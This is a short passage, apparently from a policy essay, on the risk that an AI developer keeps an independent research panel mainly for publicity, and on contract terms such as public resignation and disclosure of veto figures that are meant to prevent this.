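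A host can also keep the panel mainly for publicity. Bak-Coleman and colleagues use the term "performative collaboration" for partnerships that serve a company's public image more than research. A developer could praise its independent panel in every safety report while vetoing the most important projects and neglecting the rest. The contract should let members resign publicly and explain why, and require the host to include the latest veto and matching figures whenever it mentions the panel in its publicity.
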